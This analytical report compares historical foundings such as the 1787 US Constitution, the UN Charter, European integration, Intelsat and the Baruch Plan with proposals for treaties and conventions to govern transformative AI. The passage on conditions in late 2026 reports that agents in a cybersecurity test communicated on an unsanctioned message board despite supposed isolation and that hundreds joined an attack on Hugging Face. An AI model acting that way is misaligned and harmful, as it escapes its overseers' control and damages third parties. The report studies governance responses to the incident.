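# Lessons from historical constitution-making for institutions to govern transformative AI

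## What constitution-making is and why AI governance is compared with it

Constitution-making is the drafting and adoption of the basic rules that settle who holds power in a political body, over what, and how the rules can change. Usually one country does it to remake its own government. Sometimes, separate self-governing political units write common rules to set up an authority above them all. American states did this in 1787, fifty governments did it at San Francisco in 1945, and six European states began doing so in 1950. The founding bargain is the exchange of powers, votes and benefits that persuades separate parties to give up some freedom of action and accept common rules.

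In *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, the historian Jill Lepore writes, "Laws govern people; constitutions govern governments." On her account, legislatures write laws, while constitutions are written by conventions, whose delegates the people elect and whose proposals the people then accept or reject. This describes many of the American state conventions of the period fairly well. It only partly fits the convention of 1787, because state legislatures picked the delegates, and it hardly fits the United Nations or the European Communities, where diplomats wrote the texts and governments and parliaments approved them. Constitution-making in the wide sense includes all of these.

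The comparison with AI rests on an expectation about how much AI will change society. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection of essays on economics, uses the term in nearly that sense. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people can do. Definitions of AGI differ, and the differences would matter in a treaty. Two papers from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, define it differently. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), AGI matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the system must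 also do the work more cheaply than the people it replaces, and the definition omits the word "cognitive", so physical work seems to count too. This stricter definition is part of a draft treaty whose temporary terms would expire within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that comes first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems doing AI research. Forethought's examples of its possible scale include algorithms becoming a hundred thousand times more efficient within a year, or an economy doubling every year. (At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes more than twenty years.) This possibility turns a question about industrial policy into one about constitutions. If the explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government,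 according to one of the notes in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Whoever wrote that project's rules on votes and vetoes would then have written something like a constitution for everybody, perhaps without meaning to. The comparison is weaker if AI progress is slower.

### Three things people call an AI constitution

The word "constitution" has at least three uses in the AI debate, and they have little in common.

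One kind of AI constitution is a list of principles for training a model. In December 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, announced "Constitutional AI", a method in which a model judges and revises its own answers against a written set of principles. Lepore (2026), in *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?*, notes that Anthropic took some of these from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. Anthropic published a longer constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Lepore sees it as a transfer of public responsibility from constitutional government to private firms. A text of this kind shapes how software behaves, but it does not create offices or give anyone a vote.

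People also use "constitution" for rules that bind a company. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump said was "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. The signatories left open whether any of this should later become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page pact as formalized self-regulation and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief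 executive, called it only "a start". "Constitution" is a generous label for the accord, because its promises are modest and, being only "morally binding" in Trump's words, could not be enforced in court.

The remaining use of "constitution" is the oldest, the founding rules of a public institution. In this case the institution would be a national or international one that holds power over AI. Forethought's draft treaty is an example.

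This report covers rules for companies and public institutions, not the principles on which a developer trains a model, although the line between them blurs. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* quotes a 2023 television interview in which Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, imagined representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions meeting to write a "governing document" on what AI systems should do and should never touch, which developers would then follow. His proposal blurs the line because an international convention would write a list of principles for models.

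### Four kinds of common authority

When separate units set up a body above themselves, the kind of body they have made depends on whom it acts on and whether it can act against a member's will.

Most international bodies are treaty organisations, which act on governments and can usually bind a government only with its consent. Their members meet, pass recommendations, pay for a secretariat and perhaps run a joint programme. A member that dislikes a proposal can decline to sign it.

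A confederation also acts on governments, but its members have agreed to settle some large matters by vote, typically war and foreign policy, so the central body can decide against a member's will. It has no tax collectors or police of its own, so it depends on its members for money and enforcement. Under the American Articles of Confederation, nine of the thirteen states could commit the union to a war, but Congress then had to ask all thirteen to pay for it.

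A supranational authority is a body that states create by treaty and whose decisions bind them even when some of them disagree. Its decisions can also bind firms and individuals directly. The European Commission can fine a company without permission from the company's home country, and national courts apply European rules even when their own government voted against them. Such an authority has only the powers that its members listed in the treaty, and in the European case adding to the list requires every member's agreement.

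In a federation, the central government acts directly on citizens within its powers, through its own taxes, courts and officers. A member state cannot block these actions. It may not even be able to block changes to the founding rules. In the United States, three quarters of the states can amend the Constitution over the objections of the rest.

Real institutions can fit more than one of these categories. The United Nations is a treaty organisation in most of its work, but its Security Council can issue orders that bind every member, provided none of the five permanent members vetoes them. To enforce these orders, the Council relies on members to supply troops and impose sanctions, much as a confederation would.

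### The founding episodes

**United States, 1781 to 1791.** The Articles of Confederation took effect in March 1781, when Maryland became the last of the thirteen states to ratify. By Lepore's count, the states wrote at least twenty constitutions between 1776 and 1787, so the founders already had experience writing them. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in September 1786 to discuss trade and called for a wider meeting. That meeting, held in Philadelphia from May to September 1787, wrote a new constitution instead of revising the Articles. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, which brought the constitution into force among the ratifying states. The new government started work in the spring of 1789. Rhode Island was the last of the thirteen states to ratify, in May 1790, and the states completed ratification of the Bill of Rights in December 1791.

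**League and United Nations, 1919 to 1945.** The victors of the First World War wrote the Covenant of the League of Nations at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919. The League began work in January 1920 without the United States, whose Senate had rejected the peace treaty. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933 and Italy in 1937. In the autumn of 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials outlined a successor at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the main voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. Fifty states met in San Francisco from April to June and signed the Charter, which came into force on 24 October 1945.

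**Europe, 1950 to 2009.** In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. Six states signed a treaty to do this in 1951. A plan for a common European army failed in the French parliament in 1954, and the same six turned to trade, founding the European Economic Community by the Treaty of Rome in 1957. The Single European Act of 1986 let member governments decide more matters by majority vote, and the Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, created the European Union. In 2004 governments signed a text they called a constitution. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, but much of its content returned in the Treaty of Lisbon, in force from December 2009.

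Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought traces it to a 1962 American law that set up a private company, COMSAT, to build such a network with other nations. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that made COMSAT the manager and gave the United States most of the votes. In return for these quick and favourable terms, the United States committed to renegotiating them. The first satellite went up in 1965, and coverage reached every continent in 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. Talks on permanent terms opened in February 1969, and the negotiators settled the text in May 1971. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973 and gave the United States a smaller role.

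Intelsat is by far the least famous of the four, and is included because of a proposal that Forethought calls "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would lead a project to build AGI with eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany), and other governments and large companies could buy shares. Members would ban the training of frontier models (the most advanced ones) outside the project. The project would hire existing AI companies to do the development. The United States would decide most questions, but a few major ones would require wider agreement. Countries that stayed out but stopped frontier training would still receive benefits, including a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. The treaty would be an interim agreement, due for renegotiation.

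By the test above, this would be a treaty organisation with majority voting. It would act on its own data centres and contractors, and each member government would have to enforce the training ban in its own country.

### How the comparison entered the AI debate

The comparison first appeared prominently in 2016, when a *New Yorker* profile reported that Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI was less than a year old, had been reading James Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Madison, a delegate from Virginia, kept the fullest record of the debates. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board, because an outsider would want to know why a handful of people in the industry got to decide. OpenAI never created the board.

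Altman's idea of a governing document revived the theme in 2023 and drew an early objection from Louise Liebeskind in The New Atlantis. Her essay imagines Thomas Newcomen, whose steam engine first drained a coal mine in 1712, calling a summit of monarchs and peasants to decide how the world should use steam. Hardly anyone at that summit could have foreseen the industrial revolution. Liebeskind argues that people deliberate slowly about any problem, and badly about problems they have not yet seen. Her objection is strong against a convention that tries to settle how AI may be used, but weaker against one that settles only who will decide such questions later and how.

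In March 2023 the political philosopher Danielle Allen, with Frankel and colleagues, argued in *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* that new technology had produced a "constitutional moment". The legal theorist Bruce Ackerman had popularised the phrase for points in American history when lawmaking of constitutional weight occurs. Allen and colleagues use it more loosely, for a transformation of political institutions, civil society, economic organisation, the state, or the way people understand them, whether or not anybody rewrites a constitution. One of their examples is the Industrial Revolution, which they say helped to end slavery and so changed who counted as an American citizen. Their paper is mostly about blockchains and decentralised social networks, and mentions AI only in passing. *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*,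 in which the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics introduces a Harvard network led by Allen, names AI alongside those technologies as a cause of the moment.

Allen has since been more guarded. In a later interview, *Prof. Allen*, Selcuk Gultasli asked her whether generative AI extends earlier media revolutions or is a new constitutional moment. She replied that she did not really have an answer. In some ways AI was an obvious continuation, she said, but the speed and scale of the change were new. Her idea also differs from Altman's. A constitutional moment in Allen's sense can pass without a convention, delegates or a text, so evidence that society is in one is not by itself evidence that anyone should copy the Philadelphia Convention.

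In *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* (2024), Rufo Guerreschi wanted to copy the Convention. Citing Altman, Guerreschi called for an intergovernmental constituent assembly for AI and proposed a summit in Geneva that June as the counterpart of the Annapolis meeting. Five to seven globally diverse states would start the process, and dozens more would follow. The history in the piece is shaky, since it has state legislatures approving the Constitution when specially elected conventions did so. But the plan does copy one real feature of the 1780s, a small first meeting that calls a larger one.

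The Stanford Digital Economy Lab borrowed more cautiously in *The Digitalist Papers*, a series of essays on AI and democracy launched in September 2024. Its model is the *Federalist Papers*, the 85 essays in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for ratifying the Constitution. The introduction by Brynjolfsson, Pentland and colleagues (2024) gives the usual account of a weak national government under the Articles, followed by a convention and then the essays. Unlike Hamilton, Madison and Jay, the Stanford contributors had no finished text to defend. The Hoover Institution (2024), reporting the launch, quotes their statement that they "do not advocate for a particular system of governance", because they think AI moves too fast for any single prescription. Some of them doubted that AI needed new institutions at all. The economist John Cochrane's essay, subtitled "Just Relax",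 argues that sensible regulation mostly follows experience with a technology. The second volume, in 2025, moved on to the economics of transformative AI.

Lepore answered Altman in 2025. Nine years after the profile, she wrote, no world governance board existed and no AI constitutional convention had met. Altman had since published a manifesto calling for "a new social contract", and Lepore thinks popular constitution-making exists precisely to replace manifestos by one man. She wants Americans to take the comparison between constitution-making and AI governance seriously, and to revive conventions and amendments as a way of dealing with AI. She concedes that no American state has held a full constitutional convention since 1986 and that no movement for a second federal one has ever succeeded.

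Forethought's series, published in January 2026 and including its March 2025 report on Intelsat, starts from governments rather than from the people. Earlier writers on an international AGI project had mostly used the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. Forethought prefers Intelsat because it expects AGI to be mainly a commercial technology, as satellite communication was. The series also includes a case study of the UN Charter and a survey of voting rules in international organisations. Forethought presents most of the series as work in progress from a line of research it does not plan to continue, and says the specifics of its Intelsat plan are almost certainly off.

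One note in the series outlines a plan closer to a founding convention than anything Altman described. When AI crossed certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and convene other nations to draft treaties for the intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks this might be feasible if governments could agree quickly enough, though the Philadelphia convention took nearly four months with only twelve states attending. Forethought is also unsure whether enforcement would work.

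## The conditions under which founding attempts succeed

Forethought's convention could work only if governments wanted a common authority when somebody proposed one, and usually they do not. The best-known theory of when they do comes from the American political scientist William Riker, who asked why some groups of states form federations while others stay separate.

Riker argued in *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964) that every federation begins as a bargain between two sets of politicians. Those who offer the bargain want to control more territory, usually because they face a military or diplomatic threat or have aggressive aims of their own, but they cannot or will not take it by conquest. Those who accept give up some independence because they fear the same threat or want a share of the same gains. *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) opens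 with Riker's remark that federalism is "the main alternative to empire" for bringing large areas under one government.

Riker restated the theory in 1975. According to Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of unsigned student notes on that later essay, he allowed the threat to be internal as well as external, and added that it must be one that only a bigger government can deal with. The added condition narrows the theory most, because nearly every state faces some threat and most respond with an alliance, which limits their independence far less. The notes include the criticism that Riker looked only at successful federations. Those are the right cases for testing a claim about necessary conditions, since one federation formed without a threat would refute it. But they don't show how often states faced a threat and did not federate, which anyone planning a new institution would want to know.

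### The American and European cases

In 1786 foreign powers were pressing on the American states. Britain kept soldiers in Great Lakes forts that it had promised in the 1783 peace treaty to leave. Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American boats. Congress could do little about either, because the states paid only a fraction of the money it requested. Congress stopped paying interest on its French loans in 1785 and defaulted on the principal in 1787.

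In August 1786, armed farmers in western Massachusetts began closing the courts that enforced debts against them. The following January, Daniel Shays, a former army captain and their best-known leader, led them against the federal arsenal at Springfield. Congress had voted in October to enlarge its army, but the states did not supply the money, and Boston merchants paid for the militia that put down the rebellion.

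Shays's Rebellion increased support for a constitutional convention, but the order of events suggests that the idea came first. The Annapolis meeting, which was about trade, issued its call for a convention only two weeks after the first court closures. Congress did not act on the call for months. It endorsed the convention on 21 February 1787, less than three weeks after the militia scattered Shays's men, though several states had already chosen delegates.

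Western land offered an opportunity alongside the threat, as Riker's theory allows. In July 1787, while the convention was meeting in Philadelphia, Congress passed its plan for turning the territory north of the Ohio River into new states. A stronger government could hold and defend that territory in a way that thirteen separate ones could not.

The conditions were present, but they do not explain why the stronger union came when it did. The states faced their gravest threat during the war of 1775 to 1783, when they wrote the Articles of Confederation, and they wrote the stronger constitution in peacetime. I suggest that a defender of Riker could explain the difference with his clause about a bigger government, since by 1787 the states had spent six years finding out what a smaller one could not do. Even then the lesson was disputable. The Anti-Federalist pamphleteer "Centinel" blamed the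 war's losses and a flood of imports, and thought the country was mistaking a temporary slump for a fault in its constitution.

The Soviet threat fits Riker's theory best, but it explains rather little about European integration in 1950. France, Italy and the Benelux countries had joined the North Atlantic alliance the year before. In *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007) asks why states that wanted to balance Soviet power would need to pool their coal, steel and trade policy, when a conventional alliance would have constrained them less. She argues that the danger came from within the group. West Germany was recovering, and its neighbours expected it to overtake them. They could attack it early, ally against it, submit to it, or use what she calls "institutional binding". This means creating common institutions that take away the rising state's freedom to use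 its strength arbitrarily, while it is still weak enough to agree.

She also argues against the view that trade was the motive. A loose free trade area would have served exporters at least as well, and when Britain proposed one in 1956, France rejected it. She admits that her two cases, postwar Europe and the nineteenth-century German customs union, are not a full test. But one more episode points her way. The plan of the early 1950s that bore most directly on the Soviet threat was the common European army, and that was the plan that failed. (Riker could have replied that by the time the French parliament killed it, in 1954, Stalin was dead and the Korean War had stopped.)

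American sponsorship was important in 1950, though neither Riker nor Eilstrup-Sangiovanni puts much weight on a sponsor. American troops were in Germany and American aid was paying for reconstruction, so France could take a risk on German recovery that it might not have taken alone. When Jean Monnet, the French planner behind the Schuman proposal, insisted on breaking up the Ruhr steel combines and making them sell their coal mines, he needed the help of the American high commissioner, John McCloy. West Germany exchanged Allied controls that applied only to Germans for common rules that applied to everybody, an exchange it could not easily have made elsewhere.

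Riker predicted in 1975 that neither the European Community nor the world would become a federation unless a significant threat appeared. An anonymous student on Wikisum calls the prediction about Europe "flat wrong", because the European Union centralised further after the Soviet threat had gone. I think this is too quick, because the European Union is not a federation. It has no army and no general power to tax, and a member can leave. But it does show that states can build a strong supranational authority without meeting Riker's conditions, and several of the institutions that people now propose for AI are closer to that than to a federation.

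### The veil of uncertainty

States that face a common danger may still fail to agree on rules. One condition that helps is ignorance about who will gain from the rules. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the "veil of uncertainty" in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). In the thought experiment of John Rawls's better-known "veil of ignorance", people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Brennan and Buchanan's parties know who they are but cannot tell how a rule will treat them over its lifetime, so each has a selfish reason to prefer a rule that is tolerable from every position.

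In a simple example, two countries race for a technology worth 100 to whichever gets it first. The race uses up 20, so the winner ends up with 80 and the loser with nothing. A treaty would avoid that loss and split the 100, giving 60 to the country that turns out to be ahead and 40 to the other. A country that puts its chance of winning at *p* expects 80*p* from the race and 60*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 20*p* from the treaty, so it expects to do better under the treaty only when *p* is below two thirds.

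Two countries that both think the race is about even will therefore sign. If one is 90 per cent sure of winning, it expects 72 from racing against 58 from the treaty, and it will refuse. They may even both refuse, if each is 70 per cent sure of itself, although they cannot both be right. (A government that dislikes gambling would sign at somewhat higher odds than these.)

At Philadelphia in 1787, George Mason of Virginia urged the wealthy delegates to protect the rights of the poorest citizens, because within a few generations their own descendants would be among the poor. This argument works for rules that last long enough for fortunes to change, but it works badly when the parties already know who is strong. The delegates knew which states were large, and they fought for weeks over votes in Congress. In 1945 the great powers knew their own strength and gave themselves vetoes in the UN Security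 Council.

Founding attempts can succeed without a veil of uncertainty about who will be stronger later. France and West Germany both expected Germany to grow, and they made a deal because each could give the other something it wanted. But without that uncertainty, the stronger party needs some other reason to sign.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and many people on both sides of the emerging Cold War thought that an arms race could end in catastrophe. If a shared danger were enough to produce a common authority, one should have emerged then. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI.

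In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control the technology. The US State Department gave the job of preparing an American position to a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and to a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's leading scientist.

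The Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, started from the fact that most of the steps that lead to a power station also lead to a bomb. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to catch them secretly diverting material, and the consultants did not believe inspectors could do this reliably. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation, whether or not it diverted material.

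The Authority would spread its plants among many countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would gain a large advantage. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the report wrongly described as useless for bombs. The United States would hand over its information, then its plants and finally its bombs, but the report set no date for ending American bomb production.

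President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, recounts that Baruch disliked being a mere "messenger boy" for a report that was already public. He changed the proposal to return mining and refining to private industry, under licence and inspection, and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources as an opening step. He also demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment.

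Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a proposal that reversed the plan's order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Arrangements for control would follow, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet objections were not all propaganda. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should keep making bombs for most of the transition. Soviet officials feared that foreign inspectors would locate targets, and one of their physicists expected any control body to be "in reality, probably… American". Henry Wallace, an American cabinet member, made a similar point to Truman. He argued that the Soviet Union had two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking it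 to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

The Baruch Plan won its final vote, which took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported from the meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune* that ten members voted in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The abstentions may have been partly Australia's idea, since a cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations records its suggestion that the two opponents abstain and list the passages they disliked. Two other accounts of the vote are mistaken. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, write that a Soviet veto defeated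 the plan on 30 December 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council.

The Commission could only recommend, however, and its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. In the summer of 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the Commission's three reports. By the time the talks stopped in November 1949, it had tested its own atomic bomb.

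The veto mattered little, despite the quarrel over it. Gromyko had already accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote. As Acheson and others pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the real sanction would be a threat of war, which no voting rule could prevent or compel.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each sufficient, and that more competent diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Each stage of a transition would have helped one side more than the other. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and many American officials did not want to give theirs up, in part because they were confident of keeping their lead. One American war plan assumed that the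 monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in 1949. In terms of the example above, the leader overestimated *p*.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the outcome might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945, if the two sides had been equal in military power, or if leaders had been far more worried about the distant future, but these were all remote possibilities. They also find a more hopeful lesson in how proposals that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. Support for these proposals was broad but short-lived, and some of it was cynical.

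In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe are careful about applying the lessons of the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, to AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas companies develop most AI. Outsiders can detect nuclear tests more easily than training runs. The bomb's danger was also clearer, because everyone had seen what it did to a city. International control of AI may be easier in one respect, since they judged that the great powers' interests in 2021 were less sharply opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. The Baruch Plan is also only one case, and the Soviet half of the record is thin. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the story to superintelligence, suggests that partial,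 targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The obvious precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the authority Baruch proposed.

In both the Schuman Plan of 1950 and the Baruch Plan, the members were one another's main danger. France and West Germany had a stronger ally with power over both of them. The Baruch Plan lacked this condition, since no one had such power over the United States and the Soviet Union.

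### A convention in one month

The plan for a one-month convention comes from a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, published by Forethought in January 2026, which is the most detailed attempt to choose the right moment for an AI founding. He proposes that governments define in advance what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would commit to its pause beforehand, and other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

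The delegates would draft treaties on much more than AI. MacAskill's list includes new weapons, the resources of space and the oceans, the rights of digital beings, and the survival of democracy once a government no longer needs human soldiers or police. He expects the United States to have the final say, because he doubts it would agree to anything else.

A founding attempt must come early enough that AI systems do not yet pose a serious risk of taking over, and that no country has pulled far ahead of the rest. Other states could then still make credible threats to steal weights, withhold essential equipment or, at the extreme, retaliate with nuclear weapons. The attempt must also come late enough for ordinary politicians to see what is coming, and for delegates to have capable AI systems to help them deliberate.

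These two requirements conflict more than the note suggests. Waiting makes the danger clearer, which helps by Riker's account, but it also makes the likely winner clearer, which removes the veil of uncertainty. The parties may therefore understand the problem best only after the best time to reach agreement has passed.

A month is also very short by historical standards.

| Founding | First formal step | Drafting the main text | In force | Total |
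|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Annapolis meeting, September 1786 | Philadelphia, almost 4 months | Ninth ratification, June 1788 | 21 months |
| United Nations | Dumbarton Oaks, August 1944 | San Francisco, 2 months | October 1945 | 14 months |
| Coal and Steel Community | Schuman Declaration, May 1950 | Paris talks, 10 months | July 1952 | 26 months |

San Francisco is the closest match, and it was quick because so much had been prepared beforehand. Van der Merwe and Hadshar trace American planning back to 1939. A State Department subcommittee met 45 times in nine months from 1942, and by the end of 1943 a draft contained all the basics of the Charter. MacAskill likewise argues that much of the work on a constitution usually happens before the convention opens, and that scheduling a convention would give people a reason to start. This is plausible, but it makes the month a deadline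 for settling texts that already exist, which would not help with the wholly new problems he hopes the convention can handle. AI assistance could speed up drafting but would do less to speed up consent, which took nine months after the Philadelphia text was finished and fifteen after the Coal and Steel treaty was signed.

MacAskill concedes that his plan is only a sketch, and that a sketch of a world federation would have looked excellent in the 1910s, before the League of Nations and the United Nations turned out to have little power. He replies that the Western allies are now far stronger than any rival, that they distrust China less than they distrusted the Soviet Union, and that narrower treaties, such as those on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and the ozone layer, have done better. These are good examples, but each treaty dealt with a single subject, whereas his convention would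 deal with a dozen at once.

MacAskill argues that the United States would have reasons to pause even if it were winning the AI race. A pause would lower the risk of theft, a broken supply chain and a pre-emptive attack. Leaders may also fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own position, and they would give up little compared with the gains to come. The central question is whether they would act on these reasons, and the precedent of 1946 is not encouraging. American officials then had similar reasons to bargain but were too sure of their lead to act on them.

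Another objection is that the plan is redundant if leaders see the explosion coming and useless if they do not. MacAskill thinks advocacy can change how many of them see it, which seems right. A harder problem is that the treaties might mean nothing once the United States had overwhelming power. He replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could build in a guarantee, such as by making further AI development an international project. The first reply relies on hope, and the second would require the United States to give up its advantage while it still had one, a step the Baruch Plan left until its last stage.

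The plan also depends on how fast the intelligence explosion happens. Delegates would arrive too late if it took days, and ordinary politics could cope if it took decades. MacAskill expects it to take months or a few years, and would have the pause begin automatically in case it went faster. The leader must also be more than a month ahead, which he expects but does not guarantee. The pause would give a rival's spies an extra month, but he thinks most countries would gain more from a seat at the convention than from anything they could steal.

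A reader commenting on MacAskill's note raised a case he had not considered, in which the intelligence explosion never comes and governments neglect slower dangers while they wait. The reader also pointed out that countries might make larger concessions now because they doubt they will ever have to honour them. This is another example of the veil of uncertainty, and it is a good argument for negotiating the terms early even if the convention meets late.

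MacAskill thinks the strongest alternative to a convention is to agree on minimal rules straight away. He prefers the convention because delegates would know more by then and more people would be paying attention. Governments could do both, but given the durations above, they may have time to finish only the early rules.

### Conditions in late 2026

Any such convention would most need the United States and China, and they have begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should stay under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The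 AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

This is roughly where Washington and Moscow stood at the end of 1945, when they had agreed only to set up a commission. Riker's conditions hold only in part. Both governments see a danger, but each sees the other as a large part of it, and no stronger power can sponsor a bargain between them.

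The distribution of compute makes the veil thinner. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in their dataset and China about 15 per cent. Their dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and the figures are now old. Washington has since tried to widen the gap with a November 2026 rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Given these numbers, an American official might well put *p* above two thirds. But the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, which is longer than MacAskill's month but too short for anyone to be certain of the result.

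The break-in of July 2026 is the best candidate for an event that could do for AI what Shays's Rebellion did for the Constitution. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". California sued the company in November.

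So far the break-in has prompted litigation more than new institutions. The voluntary White House accord and the incident channel with China both came within about two months of it, but the timing alone does not show that it caused either, and neither gives a common body any power. The break-in killed nobody, and the damage was hard for the public to picture. Governments also had no official proposal ready to act on. When Shays's rebels marched on Springfield in the winter of 1786, Congress already had a call for a convention with a date and a place, whereas in July 2026 there was MacAskill's sketch, which no government had endorsed.

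## Who drafts the text, in secret or in public

When governments decide to act, whoever has a text ready gains an advantage over the people who must respond to it. That advantage is limited because someone else usually decides who may take part in the drafting, and a third party must approve the result. The political theorist Jon Elster explained how these limits work in a lecture that later researchers still build on.

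Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, uses the term "upstream constraints" for the limits placed on an assembly before it meets by whoever convenes it and whoever chooses the delegates. Congress convened the Philadelphia convention and asked only for a revision of the Articles of Confederation, while the state legislatures chose the delegates. Delaware's legislature told its delegates to insist on an equal vote for every state. The delegates had asked for this instruction themselves, presumably because a negotiator with orders is harder to push.

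The people who must approve the finished text impose downstream constraints on its drafters, who avoid proposing anything they know those people would reject. In 1789 the French king claimed a veto over the new constitution, and he was certain to use it unless the constitution also gave him a veto over laws.

But assemblies often ignore their instructions, and as Elster says, "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint". The Philadelphia delegates disobeyed Congress by writing a new constitution, sending it to special state conventions instead of the legislatures, and letting nine states bring it into force, although the Articles required all thirteen to agree to any change. Elster thinks this was to be expected, because a country calls an assembly when the old regime has failed, and delegates see little reason to obey that regime.

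### Arguing and bargaining

Elster distinguishes two ways delegates in an assembly try to get agreement. They argue when they try to persuade others that a proposal is fair or would work, and they bargain when they trade votes or make threats. The strongest threats rest on forces outside the assembly, such as armies, crowds and foreign allies. On 30 June 1787 Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied five days later that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would, and he mentioned the gallows. Both sides later rephrased their threats as warnings, meaning predictions of events they could not control.

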